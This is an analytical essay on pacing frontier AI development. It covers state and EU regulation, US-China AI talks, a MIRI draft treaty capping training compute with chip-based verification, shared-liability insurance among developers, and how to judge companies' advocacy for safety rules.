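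State laws carry real penalties, but a fine of $1 million would not deter a company that expected to gain billions by being first. California's law also holds each developer to a policy the developer writes itself, which gives developers a reason to promise little. Zvi says that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for this law separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the document the state can enforce is not the one the company presents as its real plan. An audit law such as Illinois's SB 315 improves on this by adding an outside check, but an auditor can only confirm that the company followed its policy, even if that policy is weak.

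In his November essay, Amodei argued that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. This matters for the first test because if Congress replaced the state laws with weaker national ones, the same companies would have to do less.

The European Commission has had the strongest powers of the three since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a general-purpose model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of $1.5 billion, and losing its European customers would cost it more. These powers also cover American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe. They are much less effective against a system that a company never releases, where a loss of control might begin, or against a developer willing to give up the European market.

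### Washington and Beijing

None of these laws would stop a race between the two countries that lead in AI. At their meeting in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Before Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

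The Shenzhen meeting produced little beyond that. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports a promise of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, days after Washington moved to tighten its technology export controls. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the summit, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has said how the other could check compliance, and the agreement places no limit on what either country's companies may build.

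The alert channel is still useful because a warning about an accident lets the other side look for the same fault and may change how dangerous each government thinks the race is. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leading country pauses and the one behind sprints to overtake it. In the model, greater fear of a catastrophe stops the follower from sprinting, but cutting its supply of chips does not.

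Amodei wants both export controls on chips and an agreement with China. His essay sets out four levels of cooperation, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, but he also asks the United States to widen its lead. Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. The two aims conflict, since a government is unlikely to trust a partner that is trying to keep it behind. But export controls also give more time if no agreement is reached, so a country that doubts it will get one has reason to keep them.

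### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, published a complete draft of a stricter arrangement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop development of more capable general AI until it could proceed safely. People could keep using existing models.

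The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and further training of an existing model with more than 10²³. Developers could carry out smaller runs, down to 10²², under monitoring. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate, so the company could not lawfully train such a model again.

Verification starts with the chips, which inspectors can count. Governments would track their manufacture and sale and move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a declared site, where inspectors could check what it was doing. The limit is low because small hidden clusters could otherwise add up. At the chips' usual training speed, 16 H100s running continuously would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ calculations.

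A limit on computation becomes less effective as researchers find ways to do more with less. The draft agreement therefore also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make compliance harder to verify. Governments would watch for such research through inspections, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. Members could respond to a breach with sanctions and, in an extreme case, disable an illegal data centre by force.

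If governments adopted it, the draft would pass the three tests better than any existing arrangement, because states would bind every company on their territory, only a few countries can make advanced chips, and the penalties are severe. Its weakest part is the ban on research. An idea for a better training method is harder for inspectors to find than a warehouse full of chips, and looking for such ideas would mean monitoring scientists. A government could abuse that power, or the power to decide whose data centre is illegal.

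The draft would also give up benefits that Amodei thinks are enormous, including cures for diseases. Whether that sacrifice seems worthwhile depends mainly on how likely one thinks developers are to align a superintelligence in time. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares will consider it small, unlike someone who thinks careful work can make the risk very small. Scher and colleagues concede that new methods of building AI could weaken the scheme and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen a year later suggest that it still does not.

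### Insurance and shared liability

Companies can sometimes have a financial stake in each other's safety without an agreement on pace. In the United States, if a nuclear accident costs more than the plant's insurance of about $500 million, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, reactor operators also set up an institute that inspects and rates their plants.

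Suppose each of four AI developers has a 5% chance a year of causing an accident that costs $40 billion. The table shows how much a developer would expect to save in a year from a one-percentage-point cut in that chance.

| Who pays for an accident | Saving if it cuts its own risk | Saving if it helps one rival cut its risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer that caused it | $400 million | Nothing |
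| All four equally | $100 million | $100 million |
| The developer that caused it pays the first $20 billion, and all four share the rest | $250 million | $50 million |

Full sharing gives a developer a reason to help its rivals but leaves it with only a quarter of the reward for improving its own systems. The mixed rule keeps more of both incentives. Inspections would also help if they let the pool charge careless members more.

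Amodei's position on liability would not create this stake. In a passage Zvi quotes, Amodei says companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. A careful company would then owe nothing for a rival's accident. This is fairer to the careful company but gives it no financial reason to share its safeguards.

Shared liability works best for accidents that are costly but survivable. A company can lose no more than it owns, so liability for damage worth ten times its assets deters it no more than liability for damage that would just bankrupt it. If a flaw in a common training method causes several accidents at once, the insurance pool may run out of money. A developer outside the pool would benefit from the members' caution without paying into it, and nobody would collect after an extinction. Insurance could still lower existential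 risk a little where the same safeguard prevents both survivable accidents and extinction, as better containment of AI agents might.

### Judging a company's advocacy

Almost every leading developer now supports some form of pacing or outside checks, but a company gives up little by saying so. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition is making companies careless, but notes that Amodei made his appeal while Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares. A public statement still helps if rivals can quote it when the company later opposes a law that would do what the company asked for.

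A lobbying record is better evidence because it concerns the specific wording of bills. Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei publicly fought a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws without a federal replacement, and he now opposes broad limits on state laws. But the draft bill that leaked in October contained language on limiting state laws that Anthropic's lobbyist had to promise to revise. Outsiders should compare what a company asks for in private drafts with what it says in essays, and look at which amendments it resists.

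Accepting a rule that could end the company's lead is the hardest of the three to fake. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has started to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while proposing that the law require 60 to 90 days. The median model holds the top place on Epoch AI's index for only about seven weeks, so a company that waited 60 days alone could lose first place. Anthropic's much shorter wait is consistent with the argument that only a common rule can make long delays bearable, but it also means that the company has not yet adopted the delay it recommends.

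A rule that delays every company equally may not put the leader at a disadvantage, since it can keep the companies in the same order. Supporting chip controls on China requires even less sacrifice from an American company, because most of the burden falls on its rivals. A more demanding test would be whether Anthropic or OpenAI supports a law that lets an evaluator it neither chose nor pays stop its next model while a competitor that has passed the same checks goes ahead.
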